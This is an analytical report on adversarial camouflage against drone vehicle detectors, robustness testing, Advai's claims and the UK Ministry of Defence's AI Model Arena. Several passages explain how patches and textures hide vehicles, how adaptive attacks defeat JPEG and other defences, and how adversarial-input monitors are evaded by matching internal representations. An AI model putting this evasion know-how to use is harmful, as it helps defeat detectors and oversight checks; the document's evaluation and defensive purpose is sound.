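Woo and Lee's 2026 experiment is close to the military problem because it used real cars seen from above. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead images and had full access to it. They then printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the cars' roofs, and strips 3.2 metres long to lay around the cars. They filmed 7,351 frames of three cars, parked and moving, in sun and shade, from about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres.

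The roof patch reduced the detector's average confidence by 66% to 80% compared with the bare car. The strips were less reliable, reducing it by 57% and 25% in two tests on parked cars in sunlight. In digital tests the strips had done better, reducing confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch.

The experiment also shows why tests of patches need a control. In the digital tests, the detector's mAP was 56 without a patch. An unoptimised random pattern on the roof reduced it to 20, and the optimised patch reduced it to 6. Simply covering the roof therefore accounted for more than 70% of the fall. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns, but their mAP figures for roof patches don't support this. Their measure for the outdoor tests compares a patched car with a bare one, so it cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the roof.

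A flat patch works only when the camera can see it. An adversarial texture covers the whole surface of an object (*PBCAT*, 2025), so it can work from more directions. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, designed one for an electric Audi in a driving simulator. They optimised it against YOLOv3, then tested it on five detectors not used in the design. The table gives the average precision (AP) for the car.

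| Detector | Ordinary car | Car with texture |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used in the design) | 90.2 | 2.2 |
| DETR | 97.6 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 14.6 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 22.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 28.1 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 28.3 |

The texture worked less well from ground level, where YOLOv3 still scored 12.5 because it could recognise the car by its visible tyres. YOLOv3 scored zero from 15 degrees or more above the ground. Liang and colleagues also printed the texture on 1:24 scale models and photographed them from several angles and distances. They found these conditions harder than the simulation, and the attack was again weakest from low angles.

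Other recent physical tests are small or indirect. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes projecting camouflage onto 3D-printed model vehicles 18 centimetres long. Some of the camouflaged vehicles went undetected, but there were too few photographs to calculate a reliable AP. *VFACamou* (2026) reports outdoor tests of printed textures against detectors of people. It counts the attack as successful in every frame where the detector misses the person. It reports that the textures stayed effective as pose, angle and distance changed.

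Together, these experiments make it plausible that a well-funded team could hide a vehicle from a known detector under favourable conditions. None of them tested a full-size military vehicle against a military drone.

### Defences

Some defences try to remove the attack before the image reaches the detector. In the NCSC experiment, Advai compressed the images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, including much of a faint overlay. Carruthers calls this highly effective at restoring the detectors' performance. He adds that a large difference between a detector's results on the compressed and uncompressed versions of an image can reveal tampering.

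Carruthers also limits the claim to gradient-based attacks, but even some of these may survive JPEG compression. *AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on changes designed to resist it. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense*, a tutorial for people who test vision models, also warns that the underlying model can remain vulnerable.

Compression is also unlikely to help much against printed patches, which make large changes to a small area and are designed to survive a camera. Specialised defences try to find the patch and erase it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 of these defences against 94 patches that hide people, made with 13 methods. The average AP across 11 undefended detectors was 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77, though its lowest score was 56. PAD averaged 76 but needed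 about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone.

The same defences may do worse against an attacker who knows about them and accounts for them when optimising the attack. Zheng and colleagues found that such an attacker could easily bypass some of the defences, but PAD remained effective. In tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes misidentified people as patches and erased them from the image. The printed patches were also less effective at a distance, with an AP of about 60 at close range and 85 at nine metres, so a patch small enough to wear may have little effect on a distant camera.

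A moving camera can help the defender. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose new viewpoints when a patch made the scene ambiguous. They report that this reduced the success rate of unfamiliar attacks by 95%. Drones constantly change their viewpoint, so a pattern that works in a single photograph may not hide a vehicle from one for long. Developers can also add attacked images to the training data, as in *PBCAT*, so that the detector learns to ignore the patterns.

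### Advai's claims and the published methods

DASA's April 2025 case study attributes several abilities to Advai. All have some precedent, but Advai has published too little to show how well its own versions work.

Sully says that a drone might fail to detect a vehicle. This is his best-supported claim, because Woo and Lee, Liang and colleagues, and others have published attacks with the same aim and tested some of them on real or model cars.

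Sully also says that a drone might read a van as a tree. Making a system give a chosen wrong label is harder than making it miss an object, but it has been possible in digital images for years. According to NC State's *New Attack Can Make AI 'See' Whatever You Want*, a technique called RisingAttacK can control what the most widely used vision systems recognise. Carruthers describes Advai's own overlay as turning a person into a tree, also in a digital image. Doing this to a real van with a printed pattern would be more impressive, and would require a detector that has "tree" among its labels. COCO, the image collection used to train many of the detectors in these studies, has no such object class. Sully may have meant the tree only as an illustration. DASA's case study doesn't name the detector or describe a test.

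The claim to make textures by both white-box and black-box methods is plausible. Liang and colleagues' texture transferred to five detectors that they had not used to design it, and *Patch of Invisibility* describes a method that doesn't need gradients. But "black-box" could mean either transferring an attack from other models or querying the target model, and Sully doesn't say which. An attack that needs thousands of queries would be useful for testing a supplier's model but much less useful against an enemy's.

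Textures that resemble existing patterns also have precedents. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage and use a fixed set of colours. On simulated people wearing them, a detector's AP fell to between 26 and 29, compared with 59 to 70 for random patterns in the same colours, which are a fairer baseline than no pattern at all. The effect carried over to other YOLO detectors, though the drop ranged from 18 to 51 points. Changing the colours largely removed the effect, which suggests that fading or mud could be a problem. The study did not include a physical test.

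Making a patch look natural usually weakens it. Miao and colleagues describe this trade-off, and the results of Zheng and colleagues support it. Undefended detectors had an AP of 71 and 73 against two methods for natural-looking patches, compared with 34 to 44 against three methods that produce more conspicuous ones. The natural patches were harder for defences to remove, but in most cases the conspicuous patches still did more damage after a defence was applied. Sully says that Advai can avoid "visually-jarring patches" but does not say how much strength the patches lose as a result.

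Bergna worked with the Ministry of Defence on 3D patches while at Advai. His *3D Adversarial Camouflage* describes vehicle textures that look like military camouflage but evade YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. The description closely matches the second phase of the Dstl patch work, so the two are probably the same project. He says the team achieved "the highest recorded 3D physical adversarial attack on object detectors" and tested a wide range of camera resolutions and heights, but he gives no figures because of a confidentiality agreement. He presents the accompanying picture of an undetected vehicle as an illustration of the project's goal, not as a test result.

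His account is evidence that Advai worked on whole-vehicle textures as well as flat patches. The record claim cannot be checked and is hard to interpret, because published attacks use different detectors, distances and measures, and a 2% result on a simulated Audi is not comparable with a result on a real lorry.

Like Frazer-Nash, Roke is a British engineering contractor that has worked on attacks of this kind. Roke says that patches it made for an unnamed customer, including one on the side of a car, caused image classifiers to identify things that were not there. It doesn't describe hiding vehicles or matching existing camouflage.

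### Whether an enemy would use such attacks

Some researchers doubt that attacks of this kind matter much outside the laboratory. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the field had concentrated on changes too small to see, although few real attackers need to be so subtle. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that people who attack AI systems in practice tend to use simple tricks and guesswork instead of optimisation.

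The objection has some force in war too. A soldier can cover a lorry with a net or tarpaulin, which also hides it from human observers. Woo and Lee's random pattern is another simple method, and it caused most of the drop in mAP without any optimisation. Camouflage is also slow to change. An army might need months to repaint its vehicles, while its opponent could retrain a detector and update every drone much sooner.

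Most of the evidence about real attackers comes from criminals, who abandon an attack if it costs more than it earns. A hostile state has specialists, time and a strong motive. If thousands of drones carry the same detector, one successful texture could protect a whole fleet of vehicles. A state is also more likely to obtain the model. Van Lier and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including an insider, cyber theft and reverse engineering of captured hardware. They still consider a successful white-box attack unlikely, because military systems have several layers of security and the attacker must then find a way to deploy the overlay. They study it because the consequences could be severe. Printed textures avoid the deployment problem, since the attacker only has to put them on his own vehicles.

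The case for military use rests on motive, means and experiments, with little or no public evidence from the field. In March 2025 DARPA (2025), the American military's research agency, told potential bidders for a programme on testing battlefield AI that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Roke says it demonstrated its patches in its customer's operational environment, but that was not use against an opponent. An army that had hidden its vehicles this way would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

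## Robustness: measuring how far performance holds

A detector in service will receive images that differ from its test images, even if no enemy uses adversarial camouflage. Its robustness is how far its performance holds on those images. Advai's general definition covers both natural changes and attacks, but researchers usually measure the two separately because a model that performs well in fog may still fail under attack.

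### Average, worst-case and certified performance

Average robustness is a model's accuracy across the natural changes it is likely to meet, such as noise, poor light or bad weather, weighted by how common each one is. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an expected value. For a list of conditions, this comes to:

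average robustness = sum over conditions *c* of (frequency of *c*) × (accuracy under *c*)

Worst-case robustness is the share of images that the model still gets right when an attacker chooses the most harmful change to each one, within a limit ε:

worst-case robustness = average over images *x* of the minimum of correct(*x* + δ), for all δ no larger than ε

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image scores 0 if any permitted change makes the model answer wrongly.

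Certified robustness counts only the images for which somebody has a mathematical proof:

certified robustness = share of images for which a proof shows that correct(*x* + δ) = 1 for every δ no larger than *r*

Nobody can try every possible change to an image. An attack test counts an image as safe when the attack fails, even though a better attack might have succeeded, so its score is an upper limit on worst-case robustness. A certified score is a lower limit, because the proof may not cover every safe image. For the same model and bound, the true figure lies between the two scores.

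In an invented example, testers run a detector on 100 pictures, each containing one vehicle, under five conditions. It finds 95% of the vehicles in clear light, 90% when the picture is rotated, 85% with camera noise, 80% in low light and 70% in fog. The average is 84% if all five conditions are equally common, but about 79% if there is fog half the time. The score for the worst condition is 70%.

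Neither figure gives the share of vehicles that the detector finds under all five conditions. It misses 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 of the 100 vehicles respectively, or 80 misses in total. If these are all different vehicles, it finds only 20 under every condition. If the vehicles missed in the other conditions are all among the 30 missed in fog, it finds 70. If the misses are independent, it finds about 41. Only picture-by-picture results can show the actual share, and they matter because an attacker can choose a different change for each picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore recommend taking the most damaging attack on each image before calculating the average.

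A certified score avoids the need to guess which attack is strongest, but its bound is usually tiny. In randomised smoothing, a common method, the program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on the label. If the winning label has a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ at 0.25, pixel values between 0 and 1, and 99% of the vote, *r* is 0.58. Spread over the 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 colour image, that is about an eighth of the smallest step in brightness that the file can store. An overlay that moves every value by 2/255 is 15 times too large for the proof to cover.

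*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise describes certified bounds as typically smaller than changes too faint to see, and as needing heavy computation. Attackers can also make changes larger than the bound. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which defeats certified defences this way with changes that still look natural. Advai's catalogue entries don't mention certified results.

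### Natural stress tests

Advai describes its method in two catalogues of assurance techniques, one run by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the other by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The entries are the company's own accounts, and DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that inclusion is not a government endorsement. Carruthers writes that three of Advai's eight entries come directly from work for clients and that another essentially describes Versus, its testing library.

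One of those clients, in the security industry, had a detector for finding objects in busy, low-quality images. According to *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023), Advai first screened the labelled training data and found poor balance between types of object and some misleading labels. It then altered the images to see which objects the detector stopped recognising. The OECD's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* lists camera noise, lighting and rotation among these alterations. It also gives the example of fog in California, which is natural but rare enough that the training data may contain little of it. Advai suggests adding artificial fog to Californian scenes and training on those.

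The academic counterpart is a corruption benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to a standard set of test photographs, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds do more harm than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older model:

corruption error = (model's total error at the five levels) ÷ (AlexNet's total error at the same levels)

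They average this over the 15 kinds and multiply by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a newer model, scored 76.7, which is 23% lower, but its error on undamaged photographs was 45% lower than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that relative robustness had hardly changed between the two generations, and that the newer model made fewer mistakes in fog because it was more accurate overall.

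ImageNet-C tests classifiers. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the same general idea to object detectors and presents a method and a software tool for testing them in bad weather.

Advai adapts such tests to a particular customer's images and objects. In the QinetiQ interview, Sully says the system shows data scientists exactly which classes have a problem. This is more useful to an army than a single average, which could hide a failure to recognise one type of vehicle. Anyone can download ImageNet-C and check a result, but only clients have access to Advai's library, and the company doesn't publish its list of disturbances, their severity or any client's scores.

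Advai's remedy also creates a problem for later tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare models for others. If a client trains on artificial fog and Advai retests with the same artificial fog, the score may rise much more than performance in real fog. The catalogue entries don't state whether Advai holds back some disturbances for the retest.

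### Operating boundaries

The next step is to turn test results into limits on use. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes these limits as "points beyond which a system is likely to fail". In symbols:

operating boundary = all conditions *c* in which accuracy under *c* ≥ the required accuracy

If the army in the earlier example requires the detector to find 85% of vehicles, it qualifies in clear light, with rotation and with camera noise, but not in low light. In fog, the result depends on the thickness. If the detector finds 93%, 90%, 86%, 70% and 48% of vehicles at five increasing levels of fog, the limit lies between the third and fourth levels. The army would then have to express "level three" as something a drone operator can observe, such as visibility in metres.

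A detector may pass tests in moderate fog and in moderate darkness but fail when the two combine. Testing ImageNet-C's corruptions one at a time takes 75 tests, while testing every pair at every combination of levels would take 2,625. Advai addresses this by using attack methods to search for failures. It says that methods for detecting adversarial weaknesses can often reveal natural ones too, and the OECD entry describes this as a "reliable method" of assessing natural robustness.

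The evidence for that claim is mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence designed against attacks, also made a model's answers considerably more stable under ordinary changes such as small shifts and blur. But attackers had already bypassed this defence, so the model would have scored poorly on a strong attack test despite being unusually stable in natural conditions. The claim is more plausible if the tester restricts the search to natural changes, such as combinations of angle and brightness. Advai says it can constrain its attacks but does not explain how. Testers can use attacks to decide where to look, but they still have to confirm any weakness with realistic images.

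Advai acknowledges that its testing is not exhaustive and that the customer needs its own experts to decide how much risk to accept. It also warns that very strict boundaries can limit a system's ability to adapt to new data. Advai doesn't publish a boundary for any named system, the accuracy required inside that boundary, or the number of images used to set it.

### Early warnings

An operating boundary is useful only if someone notices when the system crosses it. Carruthers (2023), in *Grant to 'Determine Real World AI Trustworthiness and Robustness'*, says that Advai's tools create "early warning systems to predict natural or adversarial issues". The grant, from the public funder UK Research and Innovation, supported work on test environments that stand in for real deployment and on metrics that predict failure. DASA lists live monitoring among Advai's tools. Advai recommended "scope modelling"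 to the security client, which lets the system detect situations it was not built for.

Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The software scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The simplest method treats low model confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, but models sometimes assign high confidence to images unlike any in their training data. Other methods compare the model's internal representation of an image with its representations of the training images.

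Such alarms can be wrong more often than right, even when the detection method is good. Suppose 2% of a drone's frames are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 frames, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones. Advai doesn't publish the detection rate or the false alarm rate for its monitoring.

Advai explains only one mechanism, which comes from its NCSC experiment. The software compares compressed and uncompressed versions of an image and rejects the image if the difference exceeds a cutoff. This method targets faint adversarial overlays, and there is no published evidence that it would detect fog or an unfamiliar lorry.

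An attacker can also evade systems designed to detect adversarial inputs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe one way to evade detection in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The attacker picks an ordinary image with a different label and alters the target image until the model's internal representations of the two match, so a monitor that looks for unusual representations misses the altered image.

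### Weak attacks and false robustness

The other half of Advai's library is adversarial attacks. The main lesson from a decade of academic work on such tests is that a weak attack makes a model look robust.

Suppose a model gives "lorry" a raw score of 40 and "car" a score of 0. Its confidence in "lorry" is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and computes the gradient of the loss as zero. A gradient attack then fails because it has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 10 changes none of the model's answers, but it lowers the confidence to 0.98 and restores a usable gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found almost exactly this in a published defence.

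Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven worked by making gradients useless, through operations that have no gradient, random changes or very long calculations. The team wrote adaptive attacks, which take account of how each defence works, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table gives four examples. The defences were tested on different images and under different limits, so the rows are not comparable.

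| Defence | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image, for example by rebuilding it from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of on-off values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

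Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data, withstood attack. A model trained this way kept 47% accuracy on small photographs when attackers could change each pixel by about 8/255. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding produced a less robust model than adversarial training alone.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test has failed. Three of them are that a one-step attack beats one with many steps, that an attack without access to the model beats one with full access, and that an attack free to change the image without limit does not always succeed. Many researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a model can show none of them and still owe its score to gradients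 that are useless to an attacker.

Croce and Hein tried to set a minimum standard with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are improved gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that still works when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences. The leaderboard also lists the lowest known accuracy for each defence under any attack, since other attacks may do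 more damage than AutoAttack.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude, however, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. They re-examined 13 defences published at major conferences and broke all of them using known techniques. By then nearly all researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But many of the original tests of the 13 defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to fit the new one.

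*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defences for language models, including those against malicious instructions hidden in text. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found worst-case performance below random guessing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale. Even adversarial training works poorly against kinds of attack it did not include, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

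Old scores are also sometimes repeated after later attacks have refuted them. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) repeat the original claim that a technique called defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5%, although Carlini and Wagner had broken the technique by 2017. They attribute the drop to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, the same weakness as in the lorry example.

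### How Advai's attack tests compare

Advai's experiment with the NCSC has this problem. Carruthers says JPEG compression is a particularly promising defence because an attacker cannot easily include it in the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues had solved this six years earlier. Their attack compresses the image when calculating the model's answer, then calculates the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps, and the attack bypassed JPEG compression on an image classifier. Carruthers doesn't describe a similar test on Advai's five detectors, so his claim that compression was highly effective holds only for an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't adapt to it.

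The ranking of detectors in that experiment may also depend on the attack. DETR, a transformer-based detector, was the most resilient. But when Liang and colleagues simulated a camouflaged car, DETR did worst of the detectors they had not used to design the texture. Researchers have since developed attacks specifically for transformer-based detectors, as in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025). Carruthers doesn't name the attack Advai used, so readers cannot tell whether it suited some of the five detectors better than others.

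A black-box test carries a similar risk. Advai's *Research overview* says that its black-box assessments use "transferable, one-shot attacks". This phrase is also the best clue to what "one shot" meant in the title of Advai's DASA contract, suggesting an attack that works without repeated queries. Such an attack is a lenient test of worst-case robustness, since it may fail only because the substitute model was too different from the model being tested.

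Digital Marketplace lists automated red-team tests among Advai's services. These can provide a useful minimum level of testing and are easy to repeat after every update. For a model with a special defence, however, Tramèr and colleagues' findings imply that a person has to design the attack. Advai offers a "tailored assessment" to customers who give it full access, which suits that work, but it has published no example of an adaptive attack on a defended system.

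### What a tester has to disclose

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 (about 8/255) and the attacker has full access to the model. The tester should also state whether the attacker knew about any defence, which attacks the test included, and how many steps or queries each was allowed. A limit on queries may be realistic for an attack on an enemy drone, but an arbitrary limit on the attacker's computing time is not, because a model that takes ten times longer to fool is no more robust.

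HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* distinguishes robust performance, measured on all images, from adversarial performance, measured only on those the model got right before the attack. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 images right at first and 400 of those after an attack, its robust performance is 40% and its adversarial performance is 50%. HEART recommends also reporting the score before the attack and showing how performance falls as the attack gets stronger.

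Sample size also matters, because a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points on 100 independent images but about three on 1,000. For natural tests, the tester should give the severity of each disturbance and state whether the developers trained on it. Advai updates its service every two weeks, so a score from its library should also include a version number.

Advai's public results meet few of these conditions. Its account of the NCSC experiment gives the source of the images and the size of the change, but not the attack or the number of steps. Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that the company found biases involving beards, glasses and sex-based features, and produced a comparative rating for non-technical buyers. It doesn't publish the rating, the scale or the systems compared. Confidentiality may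 justify withholding a client's results and the most effective attacks, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the attacker's assumed access, the limit on changes and the number of images. A tester can usually disclose these without helping anyone repeat the attack.

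## The AI Model Arena: comparing suppliers' models for procurement

A procurement team choosing between detectors can rarely compare suppliers' own scores, because each firm chooses its own test images and conditions. The AI Model Arena is the Ministry of Defence's attempt to put every supplier's model through the same tests. It probably gives Advai more influence over what the armed forces buy than any of the company's earlier defence work.

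### From the Royal Navy's test to the Arena

The Arena grew out of the Royal Navy's side-by-side test with Advai and ACE. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) describes the test as the ministry's first independent comparison of several suppliers' models, but gives no date, task, number of suppliers or result. The test shows that Advai had experience of such comparisons, but not whether the Navy ended up with the best model.

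DAIC announced the Arena as a pilot on 10 November 2025 and aimed to have it live by its DAIC Connect event in March 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that it went live that month. DAIC does not appear to have publicly confirmed the launch or published any results. In September 2026 the ministry told competition entrants to register on the Arena, so it was open to suppliers by then.

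*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), an outside assessment by the Washington research organisation CSIS, calls the Arena "a working pilot". It recommends protected funding, more use cases and secure facilities for classified tests, and points out that suppliers have no published plan of future competitions to prepare for.

### From use case to leaderboard

Each comparison starts with a use case, such as detecting objects or retrieving information. According to Fawcett, writing for Advai, the company then works with the customer to design tests that will produce the evidence needed for a purchase. Suppliers submit trained models through a common API (a standard software connection), and every model is put through the same tests. The results appear on a secure dashboard with live leaderboards. Suppliers also receive feedback they can use to improve their models.

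DAIC lists four categories of test: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Fawcett lists only the last three, although he includes performance later in the same article. The difference could still affect a score, because Advai defines reliability as consistent behaviour under normal conditions, which is close to ordinary accuracy. If the leaderboard counted performance and reliability separately and weighted all four categories equally, tests under normal conditions could account for about half of the total.

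The Arena is an early filter. DAIC plans to pass promising models to the ministry's innovation programmes for more comprehensive testing before deployment, so a high place on the leaderboard does not bring a contract or permission to use the model. In the same announcement, DAIC predicts that the approach will eventually give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time, which would make the later tests largely unnecessary. The Arena's role as an early filter is easier to believe than this prediction, at least until DAIC publishes a comparison between Arena scores and the results of fuller tests.

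### The weight of each score

A leaderboard that ranks models by a single number has to combine the categories somehow. In an invented example, testers score two detectors on clean images, on images degraded by fog or noise, and on images altered by an attacker. The overall score is

overall score = (weight × score on clean images) + (weight × score on degraded images) + (weight × score on attacked images)

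where the three weights add up to one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90% | 86% |
| Degraded images | 80% | 82% |
| Attacked images | 30% | 60% |
| Overall, with equal weights | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| Overall, with weights of 90%, 5% and 5% | 86.5% | 84.5% |

Model B scores more than nine points higher than Model A when the three categories have equal weight, but Model A scores two points higher when clean images carry 90% of the weight. Model A leads whenever clean images carry more than 80%, if the other two categories split the rest equally.

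Weights that match how often each condition occurs can become wrong once the army buys a model. Such weights favour A, because most of a drone's images will be ordinary ones. But an enemy who discovers that A misses 70% of vehicles with an adversarial texture has a good reason to put the texture on more vehicles, which would raise the share of attacked images.

A minimum score in each category would deal with this more directly. If the army required 50% on attacked images, A would fail however well it did on the others. B is the safer choice, but if no enemy ever uses such attacks, it will miss 40 more vehicles than A in every thousand under clean conditions. The choice depends on a military judgement about the likely opponent, which a testing company is not well placed to make alone.

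Neither DAIC nor Advai has published the Arena's weights or minimum scores, or said whether the leaderboard combines the categories. If the dashboard shows them separately, officials would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for better resistance to attack, and different officials might rank the same models differently. Suppliers also need to know how scores will be weighed before they enter, since a firm that expects accuracy on clean images to count most has little reason to spend money on resisting attacks.

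### Luck at the top of the leaderboard

The Arena's capacity of up to 100 models creates a statistical problem. Suppose 100 suppliers enter equally good detectors, each of which gets 90% of images right in the long run, and the testers use 1,000 images. A detector's score will vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of the variation) of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

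The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. Luck therefore adds about 2.4 points to the winner's score:

2.5 × 0.95 ≈ 2.4

The winner would score about 92.4% and the last-placed model about 87.6%, although there is nothing to choose between them.

A better model can also lose by chance. If one of the 100 detectors has a true accuracy of 91% and the rest have 90%, the better one will come first only about one time in twelve. A first round that kept the top 20 would eliminate it about 41% of the time.

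These figures assume that the models make independent errors. In practice they are all tested on the same images, and many of them will miss the same lorry half hidden by trees. Shared errors raise or lower all the scores together and don't affect the ranking. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, luck would put the winner about 1.7 points above the average, instead of 2.4.

The simplest remedy is a larger test. With 10,000 images and independent errors, the winner's advantage from luck falls to about 0.75 points, and the 91% detector is almost certain to finish in the top 20. Testers can also retest the leading models on new images. A model that was lucky in the first round is no more likely than its rivals to be lucky in the second, so its new score is a fairer estimate of its accuracy. Testers who can do neither should treat models within two or three points of each other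 as tied and choose between them on other grounds.

### The drone-swarm competition

The most detailed public record of the Arena in use concerns a competition that the UK Ministry of Defence opened on 3 September 2026. The ministry's *UK4 Notice* specifies computer vision for autonomous drones that work over land as part of an AI-enabled swarm. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a republished copy, gives the value as £2.5 million and the closing date as 15 September.

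The sponsor is a taskforce that the government announced in June 2026 to get AI into military use quickly. It has £100 million and reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. Swarms are one of its four priorities.

| Stage | Planned dates | What suppliers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September to 11 October 2026 | Show how their models perform on a military object-detection task |
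| 2 | 14 to 30 October 2026 | Work with military users and develop their models on increasingly representative data |
| 3 | Early 2027 | Develop models rapidly and show that they are suitable for continued joint work |

In the notice, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to assess suppliers on how their models perform "rather than on written proposals alone", so written proposals may still count. The ministry also wanted to identify the strongest teams, not just the strongest models, and looked for firms willing to work closely with it. A leaderboard can't measure those qualities, so officials presumably have to judge them.

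The notice's description of the competition doesn't include adversarial tests, and the listed criteria don't include robustness or security, although both are among DAIC's four categories. This is only weak evidence that the ministry left them out, because it planned to explain the first dataset and the evaluation approach at an online session on 9 September. If it did, the omission would matter more here than in most uses of AI, because one texture could work against every drone in the swarm.

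Stage 2 was due to end on 30 October, when the ministry planned to begin its evaluations. By early December it had not published the number of entrants, their scores or the names of the firms that reached Stage 2. It may still have been choosing suppliers for Stage 3, and it may never publish the scores, because they would help an opponent find the detectors' weaknesses.

### Speed

Fawcett claims that customers can use the Arena to evaluate "up to 20 times more models, in half the time", for less than the cost of a traditional pilot. Taken literally, this means testing up to 40 times as many models per month. He does not describe the traditional pilot or give any data. He published the claim in November 2025, about four months before the reported launch, so it can't be a result from the Arena. The 20-fold figure would match the advertised capacity of 100 models if a traditional pilot compared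 five.

The claim about numbers is plausible, because testing an extra model takes little time once the tests exist. Suppose it takes eight weeks to agree on the tests and collect and label the images, and each model then needs an hour of computing. Testing five models takes eight weeks and five hours, while testing 100 takes eight weeks and about four days. Iterated attacks need far more computing, but the testers can run them on several machines at once.

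The claim about time is harder to assess. Designing the tests takes up most of the eight weeks in the example, and automatic scoring does not shorten that work. The Arena could still save months if staff would otherwise have to install and try each supplier's system in turn. It could also save time on later use cases if Advai reused its tests, though suppliers would then have more opportunity to prepare for them.

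The swarm competition is some evidence of speed. The ministry planned to finish Stage 2 about eight weeks after the notice, with two full days between the first two stages. It could hardly have chosen the Stage 2 suppliers that quickly without scoring most entries automatically. But the dates were indicative, and the ministry hasn't confirmed that it kept to them.

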